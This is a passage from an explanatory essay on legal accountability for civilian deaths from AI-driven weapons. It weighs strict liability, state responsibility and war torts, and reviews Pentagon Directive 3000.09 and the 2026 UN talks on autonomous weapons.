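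Canadian courts accept offences for which the defendant escapes conviction by proving that he took all reasonable care. A weapons offence with that defence would be much fairer. It would also no longer impose liability without fault, because it would amount to negligence with the burden of proof on the accused.

### State responsibility and Crootof's war torts

A state can break international law even if none of its officials has committed a crime. Under general rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and no one has to prove that an official had a guilty mind unless the rule in question requires it. A court judging the state could therefore consider the six approvers' omissions together, which a criminal court can't do. If the army as a whole failed to do everything feasible to verify the depot, the state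 owes reparation even if none of the six is convicted.

Collecting compensation from a state is difficult. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and states generally have immunity in other countries' courts for what their armies do in war. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the court. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. A case over Minab would be harder to bring, because in 2018 the United States announced that it was ending a friendship treaty that Iran had partly relied on to bring the airliner case.

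State responsibility also requires a breach. If the army took every feasible precaution and still killed the caretaker, his family has no claim. In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy called "war torts". A tort is a private-law wrong that leads to compensation. Under her proposal, states would pay for serious violations caused by autonomous weapons even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. In a 2022 article she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful acts of war, with or without AI.

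States have accepted a similar rule for objects they launch into space. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object is liable for damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

However, satellites rarely hit anyone, so that promise cost little. A government that strikes thousands of targets in a war would owe much more, and the governments with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to agree to this. A rich state might also treat the payments as a running cost and keep a careless targeting process. Crootof's proposal is still the best of these for the caretaker's family, provided that it doesn't replace prosecutions.

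| Approach | What victims could get | What it implies about blame |
|---|---|---|
| Strict criminal liability | A conviction, but not necessarily money | Labels a person a criminal, even if that person was careful |
| State responsibility | Reparation, usually through their own government | The state broke the law, and no individual is necessarily to blame |
| War torts | Compensation, even after a lawful attack | Nobody is necessarily to blame |

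### Directive 3000.09

Governments have agreed to much less than this. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each strike, but anyone who authorises or operates the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

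For many autonomous weapons, three senior officials must also give approval before development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. This identifies some of the decision-makers in advance, but it adds another group of approvers, and the directive doesn't make any of them answerable for a later strike.

NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. In a June letter to Hegseth, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. The Pentagon had still not released the new version by late September, according to *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026), a news report relaying the Washington Post.

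In Small Wars Journal's summary, NSPM-11 also holds commanders at every level "personally accountable", in language that resembles the Senior Managers Regime. But the obligations listed beside it concern censorship, ideological bias and unauthorised surveillance, and a commander whose AI agent kills a caretaker has not breached any of these.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft produced by a group of government experts in December, repeated the 2019 principle that responsibility can't pass to machines. It would require states to investigate incidents and ensure individual accountability, partly by keeping the weapons within a "responsible chain of human command and control". It also recommended understandable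 screens, training, and measures against automation bias. The draft didn't specify who in the chain should answer for a strike, so an army might comply even if it had six careless approvers.

A later draft went further by requiring the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability matters for approval logs because a record of what the commander saw is much less useful if nobody can reconstruct what the weapon then did.

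The experts adopted their final report by consensus in early September 2026, without those four requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that they also removed references to design and development, which makes the text less relevant to vendors and to the reviewer who certifies an agent. The text still included human control and judgement. But according to Yu, anonymous sources told the Washington Post that negotiators had deleted a requirement for human review before an attack on a target selected by AI. The same sources said that American and Russian diplomats, with about ten legal experts each, led the rewriting in the last 15 hours.

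The text may not cover the agent in the military chain. In a United Nations transcript of the final session, the chair distinguishes between a specific group of targets that people have chosen and a category within which the weapon chooses targets. Only the second clearly falls within the definition. An army could argue that people had chosen the targets because the commander approved every building on the list, even though the agent decides which one to strike and when.

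Even states that supported the report disagreed about what it changed. Türkiye said the report created no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no new standard. At a later meeting to prepare the review conference, Russia said states should decide for themselves how to exercise control, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute.

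Before the review conference in November, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, and seven formally proposed starting talks. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any accord in 2028 will need the consent of Russia and the United States, both of which pushed for the weaker text in September.
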